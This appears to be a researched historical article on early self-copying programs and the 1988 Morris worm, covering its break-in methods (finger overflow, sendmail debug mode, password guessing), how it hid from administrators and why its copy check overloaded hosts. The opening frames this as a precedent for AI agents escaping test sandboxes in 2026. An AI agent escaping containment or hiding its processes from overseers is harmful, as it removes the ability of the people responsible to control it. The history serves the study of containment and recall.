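# The 1988 Morris worm and later research software that escaped its intended scope, as precedents for AI agents

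## What is a worm, and what had experiments with self-copying programs shown before 1988?

The Morris worm was a self-copying program that spread across the Internet in November 1988 and overloaded many of the machines it reached. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November, and by the next morning it was running at many of the large American research centres. It destroyed no files, but its test for whether a copy was already running on a machine was badly designed, so copies piled up until the machine could do little else. The episode bears on how far anyone can assume that experimental code on a networked machine will stay where its author put it, a question that returned in 2026, when AI agents left the test environments that their developers had built for them.

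Engineers and students had been experimenting with self-copying code since 1971, years before the Morris worm. Several of them described first-hand how they tried to control their programs and what went wrong.

### Terms

A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one host (a computer connected to a network) to another. A virus is a piece of code that attaches itself to other programs and runs only when somebody runs them. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed Morris's program, makes the same distinction in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) and calls the program a worm because of how it spread. Many accounts from the time call it a virus. Spafford suspects that journalists did so because viruses were the only such programs they had encountered.

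Containment means the measures that keep an experimental program on the machines meant for it, from unplugging a cable to making an agreement with the machines' owners. In *Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems* (1989), Tom Duff, a programmer at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, describes the ideal as a machine that experimenters can cut off from all communications equipment, with disks and tapes that they can wipe and reload with old data. He concedes that people often have to settle for less. One common compromise is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach. A sandbox usually shares a physical computer or a network with other work, so its barriers are software and can have faults.

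Recall is a way for the author to stop every running copy after release. An ordinary program on the author's own computer does not need one, since the author can switch it off. Copies on other people's machines are harder to stop, because the author may have no account there and may not know which machines they are on.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and using other tools. Developers test what agents can do or tend to do, and they often run these tests, called evaluations, in a sandbox. An agent that can run commands and open a network connection can get out without copying itself, because it can act on a distant machine while the model stays where it was.

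In an escape, a program reaches machines that its author or tester did not mean it to reach. In an overrun, the author releases the program on purpose, but it spreads further or does more than the author meant. Morris's program was an overrun, because he deliberately launched it onto the Internet and meant it to spread. Investigators can ask which barrier failed after an escape, but after an overrun there may be no barrier to inspect, because the author chose to release the program. The only limits are then those the author wrote into the program and any means of recall the author prepared.

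### The Internet of 1988

The network Morris chose was small and belonged mostly to researchers. *Computer Security* (1989), a General Accounting Office report for the US Congress, put it at more than 60,000 host computers on over 500 networks, which were run by universities, federal agencies, companies and the military. At least half a million people used it, mainly for email, but also to transfer files and work on distant supercomputers. It had grown fast, from about 200 hosts listed in a network database in 1982 to about 20,000 in early 1987. Classified systems were separate from it.

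No one managed the Internet as a whole. Each site looked after the security of its own computers, an arrangement that dated from the Arpanet, the experimental Defense Department network, begun in 1969, from which the Internet grew. Researchers often managed a site's machines part-time, and users told GAO that these managers frequently cared little about security. Unix, the most common operating system (the basic software that runs a computer's other programs), let users list other machines from which they could log in without a password, and many sites found this too convenient to forbid. Passwords were also weak, and GAO cites a study of over 100 password files in which guesses based only on the account name worked for up to 30 percent of passwords.

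The machines also ran similar software. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of Unix, and several manufacturers had built their versions on the one that Berkeley distributed. A flaw in one machine's software was therefore likely to be present in many others. Morris's program spread widely even though it could run on only two families of computer, Digital's VAX and Sun's Sun 3, running Berkeley-derived Unix. Specialists had long known that Unix had security weaknesses, but Spafford writes that the scope of the break-ins surprised almost everyone.

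### Creeper and ANIMAL

The oldest of these experiments was Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 to demonstrate that a program could move from one computer to another. Thomas worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the engineering firm that did much of the work on the Arpanet, on a system named RSEXEC that allowed such moves. A job might move from a busy machine on the East Coast to one on the West Coast, where it was still early morning. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, Tenex, open a connection, transfer itself and its files there, and start running again. It occupied one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving.

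In 2014 answers reproduced in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson explained what led to Reaper, a second program that moved through the network finding and terminating copies of Creeper. He thought he had imagined programs that would come across a pointer to data elsewhere and split off a copy to process it. Each copy would normally finish its work and stop, but a faulty one might fail to notice that it had already visited a data set and go on copying itself and jumping from site to site forever. Asked elsewhere in the interview for his motive, he gave only the satisfaction of having done it, so calling Reaper a planned safety measure would be an overstatement.

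It did work as a way to recall Creeper, because at most 28 sites ran Tenex, few enough for a simple program to keep a list and visit each one. Creeper could move only to sites whose operators had agreed to install RSEXEC. BBN's staff ran it a few times, mostly on their own machines. Tomlinson remembered no unintended problems on any of them, but he was looking back more than forty years and had kept no code.

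In 1975, John Walker's game ANIMAL spread by copying itself between users' directories (folders of files) on Univac mainframes, central computers shared by hundreds of people. Walker worked for a large engineering company that used one. The game guessed which animal the player was thinking of, and other Univac sites kept asking for it. Tired of mailing magnetic tapes, Walker wrote PERVADE, a routine that ran unseen while the player answered questions. He writes in *The Animal Episode* that the routine looked through every directory the player had permission to change and put the current version of the game into each one that lacked it. Other users found the game in their shared directories and ran it, which spread it further. Sooner or later a privileged user played, and ANIMAL entered the system library. It broke no rule of the operating system and exploited no bug, because it used only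 permissions that its players already had.

Walker released the game in San Francisco, and about a week later it had reached another company machine near Washington, D.C. It then spread on tapes to other firms' installations. At one site, engineers who meant to start a design program got the prompt "Think of an animal." Walker had designed PERVADE with great care to avoid damage. It never overwrote an unrelated file of the same name, and it replaced old copies of the game instead of adding new ones, so each directory held at most one copy. He mentions two variants he never released, PERVADE SQUARED and PERVADE FACTORIAL, which would have filled up all the files on a system.

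Walker's colleagues proposed a hunter program that would replace every copy of ANIMAL and delete itself on a set date. He pointed out that a single surviving copy could start the spread again, and that sites kept old copies on archive tapes for decades. ANIMAL stopped spreading in 1976, when Univac changed the format of its file tables for unrelated reasons. PERVADE could no longer find any directory that passed its safety checks, so it stopped copying the game rather than malfunctioning. It is debatable whether ANIMAL exceeded its intended scope, since Walker wanted wide distribution and got it, but he could not choose which systems received the program or withdraw it.

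### The Xerox PARC worms

The fullest early account comes from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, where John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked among more than 100 desk-side Alto computers joined by a local network. At night many of the Altos ran only a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use all the Altos in the building as one computer with 100 processors. They called the programs they wrote for this worms, after the "tapeworm" that roams a computer network in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. They used "worm" to mean the entire computation, and each participating machine ran one segment of it. Many worms needed only three or four segments.

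According to Shoch and Hupp, a worm segment that needed another machine sent an inquiry to the other Altos one at a time, in order of network number. An Alto running the memory test replied that it was free. The segment then sent it a request to restart over the network and load a copy of the segment's own program. After that, all the segments exchanged status reports. When one had sent no report for long enough, the others presumed its machine lost and assigned one segment to find a replacement. Users could reclaim an Alto at any time by restarting it.

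The worms were contained partly by how the machines worked and partly by an understanding with their owners. No one could take over an Alto remotely unless the program already running on it accepted the request to restart. Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, and the researchers called writing to it "a profoundly antisocial act", so they left the code that operates the disk out of the worm programs. This was more reliable than a rule against touching disks, because even a malfunctioning worm had no means of writing to one. A worm could still use files on the network's shared servers.

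One night early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test its control mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, it ran briefly until the worm took over the machine and loaded its program, and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp could only speculate about the cause. They thought that a copy of the worm had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that the code a new segment has to run first no longer worked. This fits what they saw, since a worm that was one segment short would load a replacement onto another machine, crash it, and still be one segment short. The rule that let a worm survive the loss of a machine would then have caused it to crash one Alto after another throughout the building.

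The researchers could not tell which machines were still running a segment of the worm. The building was large and some of the Altos were behind locked doors, so they might never have caught up with the worm by going from room to room. But they had vaguely worried about something like this beforehand and had built an emergency stop into the worm mechanism. A separate control program could send a special packet, a short unit of network data, that made every running segment stop no matter what else it was doing. They sent it, and all worm activity ceased. This still left 100 crashed Altos around the building. A crashed Alto has no program running and cannot respond to the network, so someone had to walk up to each one and restart it.

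By the definitions above this was an overrun, though it stayed inside the building. The researchers had started the worm on purpose, on machines whose users had accepted such programs, and it grew from a few of those machines to about a hundred. The recall succeeded because the researchers had written it in advance and every segment was on a network they could address. They were probably also lucky. If corruption could spoil the code that started a segment, it could presumably have spoiled the code that listened for the stop packet.

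The same article describes subtler ways for a worm to grow. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the repeater between them, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and recruits a replacement. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. A link that carries messages in only one direction causes a similar problem, because one host still receives reports while the other receives none and starts a replacement. In both cases the program has wrong information about how many copies are running. Shoch and Hupp admitted that they did not yet fully understand the instability. Their remedies were to have segments exchange more information, to make a segment destroy itself if it repeatedly received no reports from the others, and to run an independent "worm watcher" on the network that logged every change and could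 shrink or shut down a worm that passed a set size. After that the worms ran without trouble until the researchers stopped them, one of them for over a month. The researchers used worms to show a cartoon of the day on screens around the building and to test the network with as many as 120 machines at once.

### Viruses at a university and at Bell Labs

Unlike the engineers at BBN and PARC, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wanted to measure a threat. In November 1983 he proposed to a security seminar a program that would insert copies of itself into other programs, and his teacher Leonard Adleman suggested the name virus. In WeLiveSecurity's *Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term* (2017), Adleman recalls that the only computer they could test it on was the one the whole department used, and that the chairman agreed. *Experiments with Computer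 Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that Cohen hid the virus in a new program that drew pictures of a user's files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials he obtained every privilege on the system in under an hour, once in less than five minutes. Even people who knew about the attack were infected.

His precautions were the most thorough of the period. He carried out every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread without him. The code did no damage and left traces so that no spread could go unnoticed. He kept its parts encrypted and cleaned the infected files after each trial. According to OpenMind's *The History of Computer Viruses*, he later said that the copying code had taken a few minutes to write, while the instruments and controls had taken almost a day. The virus did not escape, but in his view the administrators reacted badly. They banned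 all further security experiments on their system, including ones meant to detect viruses, and he spent months failing to get permission elsewhere. He argued that such bans stop only people who would have asked permission. In July 1984 he got two weeks on a Univac, where he used a system dedicated to the test, with a single disk and terminal, close to the ideal that Duff later described.

Duff's own experiment showed the limits of those precautions. In 1987, at Bell Labs, he wrote a 331-byte virus that hid in the unused space at the end of program files. For months it barely spread. On 10 September he planted it in 48 users' directories on the busiest machine in his centre, and it infected a standard word-counting command. The laboratory's automatic system for distributing software updates then delivered the infected command to 45 other computers. When Duff stopped the experiment eight days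 later, 466 files on 46 systems were infected. The virus had also reached a computer on which two colleagues were building a more secure version of Unix. They had not accepted his clean-up program, so the virus kept spreading there, and one of them spent a night and a half tracking down what he thought were his own bugs. Cleaning the other machines took about two weeks, partly because the clean-up program crashed about sixteen machines each time Duff sent it out. Almost a year after the experiment the virus reappeared, apparently from backups on disks that could not be erased.

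Duff himself calls the virus's arrival on the more secure machine an escape. He names the distribution system as a way for such a virus to spread more widely, but he says the infected command was shipped inadvertently. He gave his account only in 1989, so it could not have served as a warning in November 1988.

### What was already in print

Other warnings were available. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) appeared in the experiment notes that circulated among the Internet's designers, with the abstract of the PARC work and an offer of the full paper. The complete article came out in March 1982 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing. It names controlling a worm's growth as the biggest problem in managing one. Six years before Morris's program, any reader could learn that a small worm left alone overnight might disable a building's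 computers, that copies multiply if they miscount each other, and that the author should have a stop signal ready before starting, which Morris did not.

The danger to networks had also been described in print. Cohen (1984) wrote that viruses could apparently spread through networks as they did through single computers, and called the threat fairly immediate. He concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which a research network could not adopt and still function as a network. Cohen (1987) repeated in a security journal article, *Computer Viruses*, that complete defence was infeasible for large classes of systems. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times ran an article about him, *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*. *Scientific American* had covered ANIMAL in 1985. In his letter to the magazine, which he put on a web page in 1996, Walker wrote that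 networks would make such things happen much faster.

In 1987 a Christmas greeting that mailed copies of itself from user to user reportedly reached IBM mainframes in over 130 countries and forced some systems to shut down. It spread by electronic mail, though, and GAO counts Morris's program as the first to spread over a network with no help from users or other programs. The earlier experiments had all depended on people cooperating, by installing RSEXEC, setting up idle Altos to accept a restart, or running an interesting new program. None of the published accounts described a worm that broke into hosts on its own.

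## How did the Morris worm get from one machine to the next?

Morris's program spread on its own. A copy running on one machine collected the names of other machines, broke into one of them and sent over a short starter program, which fetched the main program. The new copy then repeated the process from its own machine.

Programmers at several universities captured copies of the worm on infected machines and reconstructed readable source code from the machine code. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, used three of these reconstructions. They agreed in all but minor details, and one compiled into a program nearly identical to the original. A team at MIT also ran the worm to watch what it did. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, report that the team considered cutting the test machines off from the network. But MIT's workstations relied on other computers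 for files and address lookups, and nobody wanted to spend the time building a system that could do without them. The team instead used a bridge, a device that joins two stretches of network and keeps local traffic local. Eichin and Rochlis write that the team would have built the isolated system if it had judged the risk of infecting other machines too great.

### Finding other hosts

A new copy of the worm first built a list of targets in memory. It ran a standard command that displays the routing table, a machine's record of which gateways lead to which networks. It also read its host's system-wide list of machines whose users could log in without a password, and a similar list for the administrator's account, which careful managers hid from ordinary users. The worm also looked in each user's mail-forwarding file, which names the machine where that person prefers to receive mail.

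The worm tried gateways first because they connect one network to another. If it could not get into any, it tried the hosts named in the files, then guessed addresses on networks beyond the gateways, and finally guessed addresses on its own host's networks. It stopped after one success and returned to its other tasks for a few minutes.

The guessed addresses probably contributed little. Spafford found that the guessing routine gave up whenever its target network was directly connected to the host, which ruled out local networks. Eichin and Rochlis never saw the worm attack a randomly generated address, and they doubt that the guessing worked at all. If the guesses did contribute little, the worm travelled mainly along links that managers and users had already set up between their machines.

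### Four ways in

The worm tried up to three methods on each target, in a fixed order, until one worked. The first was the remote shell, a Berkeley service for running commands on another machine. The worm was written on the assumption that machines on its host's list of trusted logins would trust that host in return, and they often did.

The designers of this service made it check which machine a request came from and accept the user identity that machine supplied. Eichin and Rochlis object that this leaves an account open even when its owner is away. A program running under someone's name on one machine could enter that person's accounts on others without any information about them. The method failed if the person had no account on the target.

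The worm's second method used finger, a service that gives information about a machine's users, such as someone's full name or whether they are logged in. The program behind it read a single line from the network into 512 bytes of memory, using a routine from the C programming language's standard library that doesn't check whether the input fits. The worm sent 536 bytes. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the program would go to when it finished. The new address pointed into the worm's own message, where a few instructions started a command interpreter, the program that carries out typed commands. The worm could then send commands to the target over the network.

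This hole came from keeping an unsafe library routine in use. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the routine was there only for compatibility with older programs, and nobody should have needed it after 1979. Spafford writes that experienced programmers knew the danger but kept using such routines, and that the C standard then being prepared included them. One of MIT's own services contained code copied from the finger program, with the same flaw, and was safe only because it exited directly and never used the overwritten address.

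The finger attack worked only on VAX machines running version 4.3 of Berkeley's Unix. Sun machines had the same flaw but arranged their memory differently, so the attack just crashed the finger program on them. Spafford asked three graduate students to write a version for the Sun 3, which took them under three hours. He also repeats a second-hand report that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about the flaw well over a year earlier. If so, at least one site could have repaired it before the worm appeared.

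The third method used sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most Berkeley-derived systems. Normally a message from another machine goes to a person's mailbox. In sendmail's debugging mode, the sender could name a set of commands as the recipient, and sendmail would run them with the message as their input. Testers used this to check that mail was reaching a site without running the routines that work out addresses. Eichin and Rochlis mention a rumour that sendmail's author added the feature to get around the security on a machine he was using for tests.

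Several people had told Berkeley that its 4.2 release came with this mode switched on, but the 4.3 release still had it on, and so did Sun's systems. Many managers also left it on deliberately, because sendmail was hard to set up for local conditions and they did not know the program well. MIT's campus computing project, Athena, had taken the trouble to turn it off. Eichin and Rochlis doubt that many sites without the source code could have done the same.

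This attack failed more often than its fame suggests, partly because many busy sites processed incoming mail only every 30 to 90 minutes, while the worm waited just two minutes for its starter program to make contact. Spafford found that on some other systems, a mistake in the mailed commands prevented the starter program from running, along with the commands that should have deleted it. He thinks this may be why many system managers found its source code in a directory for temporary files.

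Between attacks on other hosts, the worm tried to guess the passwords of its own host's users. Unix stored every user's encrypted password in a file that all users could read, because ordinary commands needed other information in it. The designers relied on nobody being able to reverse the encryption. But an intruder could encrypt a guess and compare the result with the file, and no security log would record the attempt, because nobody had tried to log in.

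To guess passwords, the worm tried an empty one, then the account name, the account name repeated, the user's own names and a name spelled backwards. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words in random order, and finally the more than 24,000 words in the system's spelling dictionary. Its encryption routine was nine times faster than Berkeley's standard one, and Spafford suspects that someone other than the worm's author wrote it. Some sites said the worm had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. According to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1989), the worm's author used information from a paper on Unix security by his father, Robert H. Morris, and Fred Grampp.

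Once it had a user's password, the worm read that person's forwarding file and personal list of trusted machines to learn where else they had accounts. It tried the same password there, since many people used one password everywhere. If that failed, it logged in as that user on the machine it was already on and tried the remote shell again, because the other machine might accept a connection from that user.

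Only the finger attack depended on a plain programming error. The other three attacks exploited software that was working as designed. Each of those designs made sense on a network whose users, including Morris, trusted one another.

### The starter program

Whichever way the worm got in, it could then run commands on the target. It sent a 99-line starter program in C, which Eichin and Rochlis call the "grappling hook", and had the target compile and run it. The worm gave this program the network address of the infecting host, the number of the port (a numbered channel for connections) on which that host was waiting, and a random number.

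The starter program connected back to the infecting host and repeated the random number. If the number was wrong, the infecting copy closed the connection at once. Spafford suggests this was to prevent anyone from collecting the worm's files by posing as a new victim. If the number was right, the starter program fetched three files. Two were compiled versions of the main program, one for the Sun 3 and one for the VAX, and the third was the starter program's source code, for use on the next host.

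The worm did not check what kind of machine it had reached, so it had the target link and start the compiled versions one at a time, Sun version first, using the local system libraries, until one ran. That copy then read all three files into memory and deleted them from the disk. If neither version ran, the worm deleted the files and gave up on that machine.

This arrangement was simple, and Morris could have attacked another make of computer just by adding another compiled file. The starter program had room for 20 files and used three, which led to speculation that he was planning a larger version. Spafford did not understand why someone who knew how to break into almost any Unix machine had included only two types. A different compiler setting would have let the Sun version run on more models of Sun. Ohio State University escaped the worm because all its known machines were of other types.

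The starter program ran on some computers that were neither VAX nor Sun. These machines could not run the main program, but they still used processor time compiling the starter program and trying to link the main one.

The worm's code did not limit where it could go. Eichin and Rochlis note that it did not distinguish between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's network. It could spread only between machines that used the Internet's protocols, so it never crossed the gateways to other kinds of network. Only incompatibility kept it off a machine or network, and for that reason most computers on the Internet were never in danger.

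### How it hid

A Unix system normally has many command interpreters running, listed among the active programs as "sh". The worm took the same name and erased the record of how it had been started. About every three minutes it split into two processes and the older one exited. The younger one continued from the same point with a new identification number and no accumulated processor time, so a system manager looking for a program that had been running for hours would usually find nothing. However, Spafford saw some copies at Purdue that had accumulated more than 600 seconds of processor time.

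The worm was also designed to hinder analysis. It prevented the system from saving an image of its memory if the worm crashed, and it scrambled nearly all the text inside the program so that a simple search would find no readable words. The scrambling was weak, and on the evening of 3 November two MIT students worked out the method and decoded everything except the built-in word list, which was scrambled slightly differently. The compiled files also still contained meaningful names for some of the routines, including "cracksome". This astonished Eichin and Rochlis, who thought it gave some support to the idea that the worm's author had released it too early.

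Before attacking some hosts, the worm checked whether their remote-login service was available by opening a connection and immediately closing it. On most systems this left an error message in the log. The messages did not include which machine had connected, but they provided some of the earliest times for the attack.

### What it did not do

The worm did not alter existing files or delete any files except its own. It left no time bombs (code set to act at a later date) and did not pass the passwords it guessed to anyone. Nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites, so Spafford could not rule out that an attacker had sent a more harmful version to a few chosen targets, though he thought this highly unlikely.

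The worm also did not seek privileged access, the administrator's power to read and change everything on a machine. When it guessed an administrator's password, it treated that account like any other. Spafford doubted that this was restraint, because he found it hard to believe that the worm's author would have left out such an opportunity if he had thought of it. Seeley points out that the worm did not need special privileges to spread. An ordinary account was enough to read the password file and open connections to other machines.

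The worm also sent no information back to Morris, and each infecting copy closed its connection once the new copy was running, so he had no channel for following the worm's progress. About one copy in fifteen tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but because of a mix-up in the code between two kinds of network connection, the byte was never sent. Analysts could not tell whether Morris meant the byte to help him monitor the worm or to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

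### From the October tests to midnight on 2 November

Cornell's staff found odd entries in their mail logs, which Gene Myers of the US government's National Computer Security Center analysed. According to Eichin and Rochlis, he found tests of the sendmail attack from 19 to 28 October and heavier testing on 29 October. Myers believed that the author was then trying to send the compiled program itself through the mail connection, which could not work because the mail protocol carried only plain text. The starter program, which appeared in the logs on 2 November, solved this problem because its source code was plain text and it could fetch the compiled files over a separate connection.

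So the author had spent two weeks testing at least one of his methods of breaking in. Spafford, judging from the code alone, thought the author had done little or no testing of the program as a whole, and added that testing more than the separate parts would not have been simple. An experimenter has to let a worm spread to see how it does so, which requires a network of machines set aside for the purpose.

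At 5:01:59 pm Eastern time on 2 November, somebody either launched the worm at Cornell or ran a last test of it. The logs show it infecting a second Cornell machine at 5:04. But Paul Graham of Harvard told the New York Times that the worm was started on a machine at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, through a remote login from Cornell, and Cliff Stoll, also at Harvard, agreed. Both accounts can be true if the Cornell run was a test.

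The machine at MIT, named prep, was open to the public. Its system logging had been broken for two weeks, and the log of its user sessions disappeared early the next morning. Seeley reports worm files on it dated about 6 pm Pacific time, or 9 pm Eastern. Spafford lists the same infection at about 6 pm Eastern, probably because he did not convert the time. His next entry, for the RAND Corporation in California, is also about three hours earlier than the times in the other two analyses.

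With those two entries corrected, the three analyses give the following sequence. Clocks on different machines disagreed, so the times are approximate.

| Eastern time, 2 November | Where the worm was running or attacking |
|---|---|
| 5:02 pm | Cornell (launch or last test) |
| 5:04 pm | a second machine at Cornell |
| 9:00 pm | prep at MIT; Stanford |
| 9:24 pm | RAND Corporation, Santa Monica |
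| 9:30 pm | University of Minnesota; a private workstation at MIT |
| 10:04 pm | a main gateway at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 10:34 pm | a gateway at Princeton |
| 10:40 pm | University of North Carolina |
| 10:48 pm | SRI International, California (midnight by another account) |
| 10:54 pm | University of Maryland |
| 11:00 pm | Sun workstations at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
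| 11:45 pm | Dartmouth College; the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory |
| 11:49 pm | University of Utah |

If the worm did start at MIT, it took about three hours to spread across the country. Several of the first machines in the table are gateways, which fits the worm's order of attack. At the University of Maryland, it got in through the finger service at 10:54 and through sendmail about half an hour later. The University of Pennsylvania's logs recorded 210 attempts over twelve hours from 10:59 pm, but none of its machines were vulnerable.

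## Why did the worm overload the machines it reached?

Hosts became unusable because dozens of copies of the worm were running on them at once. A single copy would hardly have slowed a host down, since it spent much of its time idle, pausing once for 30 seconds and once for two minutes in every round of work. The worm had an infection check that should have kept copies from accumulating. A new copy looked for another one on the same host, and if it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. But about one copy in seven skipped the check, and the check often failed when copies did run it.

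Seeley, who worked at the University of Utah, gives a timeline of the overload on its computer science department's central machine. The machine's load average, meaning the average number of programs ready to run over the last minute, was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening, and at 5 the machine became noticeably slower. The worm got in at 11:49 pm Eastern time on 2 November. The load average reached 5 at 12:21 am, 7 at 12:41 and 16 at 1:01. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running programs, and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, also at Utah, killed the copies at 1:20, but about twenty minutes later new ones had pushed the load average to 27. He shut the machine down at 1:49. By 2:21 it was running again with a load average of 37, even though he had been killing copies continuously.

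Spafford gives Utah a load average of 100, probably because he confused the load average with the limit of 100 programs. He also reports that Princeton's main machine reached a load average of 68 and crashed. His own machines at Purdue were so slow the next morning that he could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He thought the cause was a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart.

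### How the infection check worked

According to Seeley's reconstruction of the code, a new copy of the worm attacked other hosts before it checked for another copy on its own host.

To check for another copy, the worm tried to connect to a fixed port on its own machine. If another copy was listening there, the two exchanged fixed numbers written into the program, as weak proof that each was a copy of the worm. Each then sent the other a random number, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which copy had to quit. Eichin and Rochlis disagree with Seeley about which copy an odd sum eliminated, but by both accounts each copy had an even chance. If the older copy lost, it stopped listening, and the new copy waited five seconds and tried to take over the port. If nothing was listening, the new copy proceeded as if it were the only one and tried to become the listener itself.

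If all this had worked, a host would have settled at one copy, because a coin toss would have removed one copy for each new one that arrived.

### The copies that skipped the check

Before checking whether the machine was already infected, a new copy drew a random number, and one time in seven it skipped the check. The check never made these copies quit, and Spafford calls them "immortal".

Later copies could not find an exempt copy either. Spafford says only that an exempt copy never looked for others, which leaves open whether others could still connect to it and make it toss for survival. Seeley, however, places the one-in-seven test at the start of the checking routine, and Eichin and Rochlis describe starting to listen for other copies as its last step. A copy that left at the start never listened, so a later copy connecting to the port reached some other copy or nothing. Seeley accordingly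 counts exempt copies as permanently safe from the toss.

The toss could remove only copies that took part in it. Exempt copies did not exit on their own either, because a copy that ran out of passwords to guess kept looking indefinitely for hosts to infect. The number of exempt copies on a host could therefore only go up until the machine crashed or somebody intervened.

Seeley thought the rule might be a precaution against a listener that had stopped responding. Spafford thought it might prevent a system manager from planting a fake copy on the port to make real ones quit. Either danger would justify exempting some copies, but not as many as one in seven.

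### Faults in the check itself

Copies that did run the check often kept running too. A copy that lost the toss set a marker in its own memory, looked at it once per round of work, and quit only if it had made enough progress guessing passwords. According to Eichin and Rochlis, it first had to collect its lists of hosts and users, try all the obvious passwords, and try ten words from its built-in list against every account. This took several rounds, each with two and a half minutes of pauses, and longer on machines with many users because the worm tried the obvious passwords on only fifty accounts at a time. Throughout, the losing copy kept attacking other hosts.

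Copies that started at about the same time could also fail to detect each other. If several arrived together on a clean host, none found a listener, and all of them tried to become one, but only one could succeed. Eichin and Rochlis found that the others kept running without listening, so later checks could not detect them, just as they could not detect exempt copies. Checks could also fail when several copies started on a host that already had a listener. If the listener lost the toss to the first newcomer, it stopped listening, and the other newcomers lost their connections and kept running. Starting at about the same time usually meant starting within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, which was not rare on a host under attack from many directions.

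Finally, the exchange of numbers had time limits. A newcomer waited up to five minutes for the listener's first reply, but only ten seconds for its random number. The listener also allowed ten seconds for each of the newcomer's numbers. On a slow machine either copy could run out of time, and the newcomer then kept running alongside the listener. Seeley says that a newcomer whose exchange failed partway never listened afterwards, so no later toss could remove it. Eichin and Rochlis say that it still tried to become the listener, so it might lose a later toss.

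### How load produced more load

Because of the time limits, the overload made itself worse. Each additional copy slowed the host, which made more exchanges time out, and each failed exchange left another copy running. Every new infection also made the host compile the starter program and link the main one. Eichin and Rochlis note that the check was especially likely to time out while the compiler was running, possibly several times over.

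Seeley uses leftover files to show how slow the machines became. If compiling a new copy took more than 30 seconds, the infecting copy reported an error and failed to delete the files it had sent. On one Utah machine, 86 sets of these files piled up in five and a half hours.

New copies kept arriving at infected machines because the copies did not share their lists of infected hosts. Each new copy started with an empty list, so it was likely to attack the host it had just come from and hosts that other copies from the same parent had infected. Each copy also cleared its list after twelve hours and could then attack the same hosts again. At MIT's Statistics Center, the staff kept removing the worm and their machines kept reinfecting one another until the staff gave up and called for help.

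The worm hid by splitting into new processes, which also made the overload worse for users. Unix lowers the priority of programs that have been running for a long time, and Spafford points out that each split restored the copy's normal priority. An old copy therefore competed with users' work as strongly as a new one. Most of the copies' work was duplicated, because every copy on a host guessed the same users' passwords and none shared its results.

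### The story of the seventh "yes"

In the common account, the worm overloaded machines because it sometimes copied itself onto ones that already had it. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), citing court documents, describes a worm that checked whether each system already had a copy and skipped those that reported one. Morris worried that system managers would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a system reported one.

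In the worm's code, the new copy checked for existing copies from inside the host, after it had already started attacking other hosts. The infecting copy did not check before breaking in. Each new copy had a random one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. The worm did not count answers, and a copy that skipped the check never received one. The same chance applied to the first copy on a clean host. If that copy skipped the check, the next one to check found no listener and ran as if it were alone. When a new copy did find a listener, a random toss decided which of the two would quit, and the older copy could lose.

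The court documents may describe what Morris planned, and his reported reason is close to the one Spafford inferred from the code. The common account also gives nearly the right number of permanent copies, because about one arrival in seven stays in either version. But it wrongly implies that the other six put no load on the host. Each made the host compile and start a full copy, which ran for several rounds even if it lost the random toss that decided which copy would quit. The common account also omits the timing faults, so one badly chosen number seems to explain the whole overload.

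The worm usually looked for a copy of itself on the machines it reached. Chris Torek of the University of Maryland, who had worked with the Berkeley team that took the worm apart, explained this within two weeks of the release in *various worm questions* (Torek, 1988). He was replying to a member of an online discussion group for Unix experts who had written that the worm's biggest flaw was having no provision against returning to an infected host. Torek listed the one-in-seven chance of not looking, a time limit that could expire before the other copy answered, and the even chance of quitting. "For whatever reasons, this did not work well," he added.

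### What one in seven means in practice

The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours, none of which started a copy. Suppose that one vulnerable host had received all 210, that each had started a copy with a one-in-seven chance of being exempt, and that nobody had killed a copy or restarted the machine. On average, 210/7 = 30 exempt copies would have been running at the end. If the rule had exempted one copy in 1,000, the average would have been 0.21.

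Each copy that arrives at a host has a 6/7 chance of not being exempt. The chance that none of *n* arrivals is exempt is therefore (6/7)^*n*, and the chance that the host has at least one exempt copy is 1 − (6/7)^*n*. Under a one-in-1,000 rule, that chance would be 1 − (999/1,000)^*n*.

| Arrivals | Expected exempt copies at one in seven | Chance of at least one at one in seven | Chance of at least one at one in 1,000 |
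|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 54% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 79% | 1% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 95% | 2% |
| 210 | 30 | over 99.9% | 19% |

At Pennsylvania's rate, a copy would have arrived about every three and a half minutes. A host would probably have had a permanent copy by the time the fifth copy arrived, after about 17 minutes.

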